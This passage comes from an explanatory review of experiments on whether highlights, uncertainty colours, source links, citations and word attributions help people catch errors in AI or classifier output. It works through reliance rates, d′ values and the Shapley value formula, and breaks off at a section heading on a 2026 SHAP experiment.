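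| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI: all / wrong / right answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% / 51.7% / 82.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| For each word | 73.0% / 57.3% / 88.6% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| For each reasoning step | 66.9% / 51.9% / 82.0% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% / 55.1% / 76.6% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

Only the coloured words changed overall agreement significantly, and they raised it. No display changed accuracy significantly. The step and whole-answer scores made people less confident in their own answers, but the coloured words did not.

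The figures above come from the paper's text, and its results table gives slightly different ones. In the table, agreement with wrong answers rises from 47.2% to 58.3% with coloured words, and agreement with right answers rises from 82.0% to 88.1%. The harm looks greater in the table's figures. They give a d′ of about 0.99 without colours and 0.97 with them, compared with 0.90 and 1.02 from the text. Neither pair of d′ values is good evidence that the colours helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

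The main differences between the two experiments are these:

| | Car search | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| What could be coloured | Measurements | Every word |
| Link between colour and error | Arranged by the researchers | Whatever the model produced |
| Easiest way to check | Ask the tool again | Open a source or search the web |
| Checking with colours | Rose when the reply was likely to be wrong | Did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers |

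### Errors that no single word contains

One of the medical questions was whether American regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before they approved it for chronic rhinosinusitis, an inflammation of the sinuses. They did, but the AI wrote that the asthma approval came after the other one, then wrote two paragraphs explaining why regulators had supposedly treated the sinus condition as more urgent. The original mistake was the word "after". Once the model had written that word, an explanation that fitted it was likely to follow, so the later words could have high probabilities even though the explanation was invented.

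Readers may also trust the uncoloured words, as some programmers did in the Codex experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level marks offer local reassurance, but they did not test this. Some participants called the marks an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise".

Another answer said that Benadryl contains no more antihistamine than Rhinocort, but also described Rhinocort as mainly a corticosteroid, which is a different type of drug. An attentive reader could notice that these statements are hard to reconcile, but no single word is obviously wrong.

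In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to think aloud while marking whatever they doubted in long AI answers. They marked single words and dates, but also whole sentences, passages and conflicts between sentences. A separate score for each word cannot show such conflicts. For example, one person asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968.

Mei and colleagues then built a tool that groups doubtful content into items to inspect, puts the most important first, and gives context and suggested actions for each. Eighteen people used both this tool and ordinary confidence cues. They checked answers more efficiently and reported less workload with the tool. The comparison did not include plain text, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary cues were better or worse than no cues.

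### Scores for reasoning steps and whole answers

The diagram of reasoning steps made people less likely to click on a link (31.8% against 55.7%) or search the web (24.7% against 34.2%) than people who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant said they did not check because the AI had already covered everything important.

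Less checking does no harm if people skip it only when the AI is right. The click records suggest that this partly happened. According to the paper's results table, web searches fell from 26.5% to 14.8% for right answers, but only from 33.2% to 31.6% for wrong ones. But link clicks fell for both. So did the share of answers where people said they relied on their own searches, which fell from 57.0% to 38.5% when the AI was wrong. The click records cover only the search panel inside the experiment, which may explain why they differ from what people reported.

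The whole-answer scores could have helped people more than they did. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Rejecting every answer with a score above 50% would have caught three of the four errors. People who saw these scores rejected only 45% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. People who saw no scores rejected 48% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones.

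Eight questions are too few to justify recommending a 50% rule, and participants had no way of knowing which cutoff to use. One wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers.

The experiment cannot show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because the displays also differed in where their scores came from and how they looked. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method. The questions were also very hard for people without medical training. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the answers right, so guiding people to check the right parts of an answer might still have done little for accuracy.

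### Highlights as deliberate friction

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture used highlights to interrupt quick, uncritical reading with what they call beneficial friction. The article doesn't give the number of participants, but Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, puts it at 140 in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*.

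The participants, all research professionals at Accenture, had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received drafts from ChatGPT and could use as much of them as they liked. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, and purple marked text that matched the prompt and outside sources. Blue text below the draft listed information from the prompt that the draft had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

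Software and people together chose what to highlight, to imitate a tool that did not yet exist. The results are therefore closer to a best case for error highlights than to a test of highlights based on the model's confidence.

People without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These are relative figures, and the article does not give the underlying detection rates. The researchers also left some errors unmarked on purpose, but the article does not report separately how many of these errors people caught. It also does not report how often people removed true statements because they were orange.

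The effect on omissions is clearer. People detected 17% of them without highlights, 48% with all three colours and 54% with orange and blue. The blue list helps with a problem from the Codex experiment, where a missing step left no token to mark. But people still missed about half of the omissions, even though the list named them. Participants' summaries were also 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts.

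People who saw highlights in all three colours took 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second than people who saw none. For people who saw only orange and blue, the increase was not significant. So the purple marks on apparently sound text seem to have slowed people down without helping them find omissions. Green marks did not clearly help in the car search either. The group with red and green did only slightly better than the group with red alone, and it was the only group significantly slower than the control group on the two easy comparisons.

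All three Accenture groups responded almost identically to the statement that they were now more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler possibility is that people who had the errors pointed out to them corrected those errors without learning how to find others, in which case their answers to the statement were accurate.

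### Less reliance on good and bad advice alike

If highlights work by adding friction, they may make people reject good answers as well as bad ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 397 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question first without help, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers asked them not to consult other sources.

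The advice came in one of four forms. The first was plain, and the second ended with a reminder to verify it. The third highlighted doubtful tokens, in strong red for those with a log probability below −1 (a probability of about 37%) and in pink for other tokens below −0.5 (about 61%). The fourth only implied the answer, so people had to work it out.

The table covers LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The shares for wrong advice are calculated from the paper's figures for how often people kept their own answers.

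| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With doubt highlights | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Doubt highlights significantly reduced over-reliance (p = 0.01). People also followed correct advice less often, but not significantly so (p = 0.1). If rejecting wrong advice counts as a detection, d′ (how well people tell wrong advice from right) rises only from 0.26 to 0.36, while the criterion c (their reluctance to reject advice) falls from 0.28 to −0.13. Most of the change is therefore a greater readiness to reject advice, right or wrong. The colours had no significant effect on the accuracy of final answers.

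The reminder did better on this task, with a d′ of about 0.70. It was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice (p = 0.04). It had no such advantage in the bean task, so this one good result among several comparisons is weak evidence for relying on reminders.

For the bean task, Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

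weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. With highlights, people completely adopted the advised number for 30% of the advice that would have improved their estimate, compared with 47% when the advice was plain (p = 0.02). The share that moved at least slightly towards helpful advice hardly changed, at 93% compared with 91%. The colours seem to have made people hesitate to copy a number without stopping it from influencing them.

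People who saw coloured highlights meant to convey doubt spent more time on the advice in both tasks and rated it less accurate and less helpful than people with plain advice did. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one (p = 0.03).

Doubt highlights lowered acceptance in this experiment but raised it in the medical one, possibly because participants here had already committed to their own answer and could return to it, while the medical participants saw the AI's answer first. The colours may also have had little connection with the errors, because the researchers altered some of GPT-4o's recommendations to get equal amounts of good and bad advice.

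*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, draws two lessons from this work. The first, that friction can shift reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad, fits the results for highlights well. The second, that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, fits less well, because people with highlights followed wrong LSAT advice less often. The Accenture experiment also counts against it, since highlights there improved error detection without changing how aware people said they were.

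### Whether the colours can be trusted in newer models

Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 for their colours because its successor, GPT-3.5, did not provide token probabilities. They caution that these probabilities may not match how often a model is right, and that training on human preferences can make the mismatch worse. A 50% cutoff that worked for GPT-3 may therefore mark the wrong numbers in a later model.

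*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a cutoff set under one prompt may not hold for the same model under another. Another problem is that doubt highlights depend on a model's confidence in text it has just written. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence matched their accuracy less well when they had given the answer than when a user had supplied it.

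Separate detectors avoid some of these problems, but people still depend on the marks being right. After their main experiment, Kamei and colleagues showed the same 12 people answers with deliberately reversed labels, and the participants scored lower on the quiz. They treat this result as preliminary. The reversed labels came last, after participants had worked through 80 answers, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. All 12 had been told that a highlight was a cue, not necessarily an error, and they could open the source documents at any time.

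## Highlights that link an answer to its source

Support highlights, which link a phrase in an answer to its source, should make checking quicker. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave students AI answers with and without these links. Students with the links worked faster and accepted more of the right answers, but also accepted many more of the wrong ones.

### How the model links its answer to the question

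In a chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning step by step as part of its answer. Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) links that reasoning to the facts in the question. After seeing eight worked examples, the model copies out the question with numbered tags around the key facts, the phrases needed to answer it. It then writes its reasoning and puts the same tags around the phrases that use those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights.

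The example below shortens one of the study's arithmetic problems, and the placing of the marks is illustrative.

| Part | Text with its marks |
|---|---|
| Question | A youth club will pay **1/5 of the cost** (fact 1) of a music festival. Arash has **¥90** (fact 2), and the festival costs **¥420** (fact 3). How much money is Arash missing? |
| Answer | The club will pay **1/5** (fact 1) × **¥420** (fact 3) = ¥84. Arash has **¥90** (fact 2). The festival costs **¥420** (fact 3), so Arash is missing ¥420 − ¥90 = ¥330. |

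The right answer is ¥246, because the club's ¥84 also counts towards the cost.

### Students with two minutes per answer

Nguyen and colleagues collected 60 right and 60 wrong answers, half to arithmetic problems and half to questions about a short passage. They made an unmarked copy of each answer by removing the tags, so both versions had the same wording. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only marked or only unmarked answers. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper or outside sources.

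| | Unmarked | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Overall accuracy if half the answers are wrong | 75.5% | 69.7% |

The loss on wrong answers is three times the gain on right ones, and the evidence for it is stronger. In a rough calculation from the published spread of the scores, assuming two groups of equal size, the loss is significant (p ≈ 0.01) and the gain is not (p ≈ 0.4). The highlights made students more reluctant to reject answers, but this response bias does not explain the whole effect, because students also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14).

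One scoring rule may exaggerate the drop in wrong answers caught with highlights. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect", which counts as a catch if the answer is wrong. The unmarked group was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often. If a tenth of its judgements timed out, none of the other group's did, and guesses replaced the timed-out judgements, the unmarked group would have caught about 67% of wrong answers and accepted about 84% of right ones. The highlighted group's catch rate would still be 12 percentage points lower, but its advantage on right answers would almost vanish.

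### Better overall accuracy with more missed errors

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, whereas models are usually right more often than that. Nguyen and colleagues estimate overall accuracy for other mixtures with a simple formula:

overall accuracy = m × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − m) × (share of wrong answers caught)

Here m is the share of answers that are right. Highlights add 5.66 points on right answers and cost 17.38 points on wrong ones, so the two displays give equal accuracy when

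5.66 × m = 17.38 × (1 − m)

This gives m = 17.38 ÷ 23.04, or about 75%. If the model is right more often than that, highlights raise overall accuracy. The next table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right.

| | Unmarked | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 749 | 803 |
| Right answers rejected | 201 | 147 |
| Wrong answers caught | 36 | 27 |
| Wrong answers missed | 14 | 23 |
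| Overall accuracy | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Overall accuracy improves by 4.5 points, while missed errors rise by more than 60%, from 14 to 23. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would have even higher overall accuracy, 95%, but would catch no errors. For someone whose job is to stop errors, the number missed is therefore a better measure than overall accuracy.

For each additional error that reviewers miss with the highlights, they reject about six fewer sound answers and save about half an hour of reading. That tradeoff may be acceptable for homework problems, but it is hard to justify for drug doses. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors when only one answer in twenty is wrong. They would probably catch a smaller share with either display.

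### The researchers' defence

Nguyen and colleagues report the loss and give separate figures for right and wrong answers because a single average could mislead. In defence of highlights, they argue that models are mostly right. They applied the formula to 17 sets of test questions and estimated that highlights would raise people's overall accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Estimated accuracy fell for all five models on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations on which the models were right only 47% to 72% of the time.

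Tagging facts with HoT also makes the models more accurate, which leaves fewer errors for people to catch. On four sets of arithmetic problems, the average accuracy of the five models rose from about 87.5% to 90.2%, so they made about a fifth fewer errors. But students missed 28% of wrong answers without highlights and 45% with them, so the number of errors that get through would still rise from about 35 to 44 per 1,000 answers. The model would have to make about 38% fewer errors to prevent that rise.

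The experiment also suggests that a developer could keep the model's gain without the reviewers' loss by having the model write the tags and then hiding them from the reviewer. Students in the unmarked group were reading HoT answers with the tags removed in this way. The same arithmetic gives about 27 missed errors per 1,000 for this approach, but reviewers would lose the time saving.

The paper warns that highlighted evidence can make a flawed answer look more trustworthy. It advises people to use HoT to inspect answers, not as proof that they are correct, and calls for further safeguards such as independent verification.

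### True facts and a false conclusion

In the festival problem, a student who follows the links will find that 1/5, ¥90 and ¥420 all match the question, and may feel that they have checked the answer. But the model makes its mistake after taking these figures from the question, when it works out the club's share and doesn't subtract it. Links from the answer to the question can confirm only the model's premises, not what it infers from them.

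Nguyen and colleagues give other examples of wrong answers that students accepted. In a problem about how long a bank of fog would take to cover a city, the model correctly took 241 minutes from the question, but multiplied it by 17 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, about how many field goals a football player had kicked in the last quarter, the model counted two that the passage mentioned together and missed a third, which it had not highlighted. A student who compared only the highlighted facts with the answer would have missed it too.

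These are selected cases, so they don't show how often each kind of mistake fooled people, but they suggest that reviewers need help with the reasoning steps as well as the facts. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph of the reasoning, compared with 66.1% with ordinary step-by-step text.

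### Numbers copied from a table

In HoT, the model writes both the answer and the tags, so it can misquote a fact and still tag it. SymGen, introduced in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), removes this risk for text based on structured data. A model summarising a basketball game writes the name of a field in the table of statistics instead of a number such as "30", and a program then copies in the value. Readers can hover over the number to see where it came from.

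The program cannot miscopy a value, but the model can still name the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the links in 20 summaries from each of two models and judged more than 99.5% of them correct. When a program instead searched the table for numbers that matched the finished text, only 35% to 46% of the links were correct.

Sixty people then judged whether game summaries agreed with the table. Each saw two summaries with links and two without, and earned a reward for every correct judgement. The researchers created errors by replacing one link with a link to another field whose value differed by no more than two. Hovering over the wrong number would show that it came from the wrong field, such as a player's assists instead of rebounds.

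People took 20% less time with the links, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier. They were no better at finding errors, even though the links exposed the kind of error the researchers had planted. They were also no worse, so the time saved looks like a real gain, unlike in the HoT experiment. But with only four summaries per person, the study could easily have missed a modest change in detection.

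It also left out errors in the words around the numbers. For example, a summary could copy both teams' scores correctly but name the wrong winner. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that SymGen can produce false sentences like this even when the links are correct.

### Links that lead to a contradiction

Links work best when the error is a mismatch between the answer and its source. *Traceable Text* tested this with AI summaries of medical notes. When a reader hovered over a phrase in the summary, the interface highlighted the matching passage in the note beside it. One summary said the doctor had ordered tests to monitor blood pressure, while the linked passage said the patient's blood pressure was stable and treatment should continue.

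Twenty people answered questions about notes whose GPT-4 summaries contained real errors. They got 70% right with the links and 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes per question with the links and 2.9 without. Their confidence was about the same either way. On summaries that medical experts had checked, accuracy was 90% with the links and 75% without, but the difference was not significant.

This is one of the largest improvements in any experiment on marked text, but some of it came from the questions. The researchers wrote them so that people had to notice and resolve the disagreement between summary and note, which directed readers to the faulty part. A patient reading a summary at home has no such question as a guide. Experts also checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

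*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a coarser link, from an answer to whole paragraphs of its source. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

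People who saw the three paragraphs judged the AI's answers about as accurately as those who saw the full article, and did so faster. The written explanations were also fast to use, but people who read them accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Paragraphs taken from the article contain no such justification, so if the AI gives the location as Alberta and the article gives it as Scotland, the reader can see the conflict. For more complex answers, such as a study's main finding, Irons and colleagues suggest that people may still need the whole article.

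### Colours and references that raise trust

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 IBM employees to rate ways of showing how well an answer agreed with its source. They ran two experiments with 104 employees each. In the first, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. For example, it called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary and listed Foxxy Cleopatra, Beyoncé's own character, as a co-star.

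Participants saw the plain answer first, then six marked versions in varying order. Their favourite version coloured every phrase on a scale from red for false to green for true. The table compares this version with the plain answer on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Plain answer | Every phrase coloured | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.31 | < 0.001 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.67 | < 0.001 |
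| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.74 | 0.03 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 5.03 | 0.27 |

Trust rose in both experiments, but the gain in perceived ease was significant only in the first. Colouring single words instead of phrases made checking seem significantly harder in the second experiment, where the answers had more marks.

Neither experiment measured whether people found errors. The researchers matched the colours to the known errors, so the ratings also don't show how people would respond to a detector that makes mistakes.

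People may have placed more trust in a system that had just given a half-wrong answer because they trusted the highlights. Do and colleagues found that trust rose among those who had already rated the plain answer as inaccurate and fell among the few who had thought it accurate. They interpret this as evidence that the highlights help people adjust their trust appropriately. Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern, because people who start with unusually high or low ratings tend to give more moderate ones the next time.

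That explanation works less well for source links, which do not identify errors. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of link on the same Beyoncé answer. Numbered references raised trust from 2.63 to 3.40, and highlighted passages in the source raised it to 3.23. But both lowered participants' ratings of how easy the answer was to check, from 4.29 to 3.81, and participants complained of feeling overwhelmed and distracted.

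The cited sentences contradicted the answer, so anyone who read them closely had reason to trust it less. But the source links always came last, after participants had already seen the errors in colour, so it is hard to tell how much trust the links alone would have created. The researchers recommend source links for building trust, and suggest letting people turn them off when ease of checking matters more.

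### Whether people open the citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results on topics such as inflation and vaccines to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. The effect was the same even when the links were broken, invented or otherwise invalid.

People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links encouraged some checking, but evidently not enough to make bad links less persuasive than good ones. The experiment also tested colours that showed the model's confidence. These lowered trust, even when green marked the confident passages. People who saw the colours clicked less and spent less time on the results, even though the colours were meant to prompt checking.

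Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, similarly found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. Perhaps they noticed that the sources were irrelevant, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations.

Few people seem to check the references in AI answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate. The sample is tiny, and some students may have already known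 the answers.

People click on sources even less often outside the laboratory. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans. When a results page included an AI Overview, Google's generated summary above the search results, they clicked on a source cited in it in only about 1% of visits. Most everyday searches probably don't need checking, so this figure doesn't measure how often people skip a check that matters.

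## Word attributions in judging claims and news

Feature attributions score how much each word affected a classifier's decision. Researchers have tested them mainly on hotel reviews, product reviews and news stories, using classifiers much simpler than today's language models. People wrote most of these texts, so participants were checking the classifier's decisions rather than AI-generated text.

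### How SHAP divides a verdict among the words

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. The Shapley values behind it share out a team's winnings according to what each player adds. In SHAP the players are the words and the winnings are the classifier's score. For word i in a text of n words, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

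The sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty set. |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only those words are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i when the words are added in random order. A word's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over all possible orders.

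Suppose a classifier scores how likely the headline "Experts praise miracle diet" is to be false, and only "experts" and "miracle" can be removed. The score is 0.5 with neither word, 0.6 with "experts" alone, 0.8 with "miracle" alone and 0.7 with both.

| Order of arrival | Change due to "experts" | Change due to "miracle" |
|---|---|---|
| "experts", then "miracle" | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 |
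| "miracle", then "experts" | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 |
| Average (the attribution) | 0 | +0.2 |

The two attributions add up to 0.2, the full difference between 0.7 and 0.5. The word "experts" moved the score by 0.1 in either order, but the two changes cancelled out. A reader would therefore see "miracle" in colour and "experts" unmarked, as if "experts" had made no difference.

The colour on "miracle" doesn't mean the word is false. The classifier may have learned that false stories often contain it, and would then give it weight in a true story too. If no expert ever praised the diet, the false word is "praise", which might not be coloured.

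An attribution also doesn't show what the score would be without the word. Subtracting the 0.2 attributed to "miracle" from the score of 0.7 gives 0.5, but the classifier's score without "miracle" is 0.6. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that lets users subtract the attributions of chosen features this way. Its interface displays a warning that the result is not what the model would predict without those features.

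The colours in a word-attribution display can mislead readers. In the SHAP display in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026), red words pushed the verdict towards "true" and blue words towards "false", so anyone who takes red as a warning would think the red words pushed it towards "false".

A 20-word text has more than a million possible subsets of words, so SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. LIME deletes words at random many times, records the classifier's score each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights become the marks. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that these weights, unlike Shapley values, need not add up to the full change in the score. Gradient methods use the network's internals to calculate how fast the score would change if the numbers that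 represent a word changed slightly. Integrated Gradients, one of these methods, adds up the changes along a path from a blank input to the actual text.

### Different classifiers with the same marks

Suppose a second classifier scores the headline 0.7 when it contains "miracle" and 0.5 when it doesn't, whether or not "experts" is present. The attributions are again 0 for "experts" and 0.2 for "miracle", so the reader sees the same display. But deleting "experts" from the full headline leaves this classifier's score unchanged, while it raises the first classifier's score from 0.7 to 0.8.

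*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a much more general result about methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the full change in the score, and linear, meaning that adding two models together adds their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. If the models can be complex enough, any attribution for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model when that feature changes slightly. Someone who has only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess whether a small change to the feature would raise or lower the score.

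Two other results concern features that tend to occur together, as words in common phrases do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. One reason is that equally accurate models can rely on different words from the same phrase. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

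These theorems limit what word attributions can reveal about a classifier, but a reviewer mainly needs to know whether its verdict is right. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation calculated from the text and the verdict adds no information for an ideal reader who already has both. Attributions can therefore help only by getting real readers to use information in the text that they would otherwise miss.

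### Hotel reviews and a classifier far better than people

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the others. Each display had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

The classifier was a linear model that gave each word a fixed weight and was right 87% of the time. The display marked the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, which showed how much each word counted but not whether it counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

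| Display | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and word marks | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Marks without a verdict helped only slightly. One participant noticed in a training example that a deceptive review often used "my" and "I", and then looked for the same pattern. Lai and Tan suspect that the marks might not have helped at all without the training examples.

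Marking words alongside the verdict made people follow it more often, even when the words were chosen at random. People followed 78.7% of verdicts with real marks and 73.4% with random ones, both significantly higher than the rate for the verdict alone. In a reanalysis, Guo and colleagues estimate that the real marks raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the random ones by 7. People were no better than chance on their own, so almost anything that made them follow the classifier more would have raised their accuracy.

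The published figures also show how well people with the real marks could tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Let r be the share of right verdicts that they followed and w the share of wrong ones:

0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787 (verdicts followed)

0.87r + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725 (correct judgements)

This gives r ≈ 79% and w ≈ 74%, so people rejected about a quarter of the wrong verdicts and about a fifth of the right ones, a d′ of only about 0.2. They would have scored 87% by accepting every verdict unread, but would have caught none of the classifier's errors.

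Lai and Tan also found that people followed the classifier more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when people were also told that this meant it was correct 5 times out of 10. Like the random marks, the percentage alone seems to have made the classifier's verdict more persuasive without giving any reason to believe it.

### Product reviews and an evenly matched classifier

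In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that in most earlier experiments, the AI would have done better alone than with the people it was helping. They therefore chose material on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative. The AI was wrong about eight of the 50 reviews in each set.

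About 100 people used each display. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's verdict and a confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw LIME highlights scored 88%. The highlights made no significant difference on either beer or book reviews.

The overall difference for beer reviews was small because highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects on LSAT questions, although those explanations were written sentences rather than highlights. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

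On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. The researchers suggest that participants learned to ignore the AI after seeing several obvious mistakes, which was possible because they found out after every review whether they had been right.

Highlights can mislead reviewers. In one example, an AI wrongly called a book review positive and highlighted its most positive sentence, which came first, although the review ended negatively. Someone who stopped at the highlight would probably have agreed with the AI. Researchers tried highlighting the best evidence for both sides when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with those verdicts less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

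Another version of this display, with convincing phrases that one of the researchers chose by hand, did no better than the version with LIME's choices. Guo and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the lack of improvement. Readers already pick up most of what a product review reveals about the writer's opinion, so the highlights had little to add. With hotel reviews, however, readers missed nearly all of the clues to deception.

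### News stories with wrong ratings

The text of a product review contains what a reader needs to judge it, but a news story can be false without any sign of it in the wording. The experiments on news give little evidence that marking words helps reviewers. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) reports that people with an AI assistant and explanations flagged significantly more fake stories than people without an assistant, but the explanations did not significantly improve performance over the assistant alone.

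In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested 406 online workers and 27 journalists on eight news items. A simulated AI rated each item's truthfulness and was wrong about two. One group saw only the ratings, another also saw highlights and a readability score, and a third saw the ratings with a written explanation. The researchers chose the highlights by hand, marking claims worth checking in yellow and emotional language in cyan, so the experiment tests well-chosen highlights rather than attributions calculated from a model.

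The online workers were right 73% of the time before they saw the AI's rating and 82% afterwards. Journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 89%. Highlights significantly increased the workers' trust in the AI and their ratings of how useful and understandable the display was. But the accuracy comparison between displays combines the AI's right and wrong ratings, so it can't show whether highlights helped people catch the wrong ones.

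Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought the workers close to the journalists' level. They base this on the gap between the two groups, which was significant with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with written explanations (p = 0.32). The gap wasn't significant without explanations either (p = 0.06), and only eight to ten journalists saw each display, so this comparison is weak evidence about which display worked best.

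The journalists and the workers both agreed with the AI less when its rating was wrong, and the journalists were better at resisting wrong ratings. Both wrong ratings were for clearly true or clearly fake stories, which the researchers chose to make the mistakes easier to spot. People would probably miss more errors in less obvious cases.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to use data from the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication. It adds participants' answers about how they usually judge whether news is reliable. About 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation, which cannot be shown by highlighting words in an article.

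### SHAP marks in a 2026 experiment

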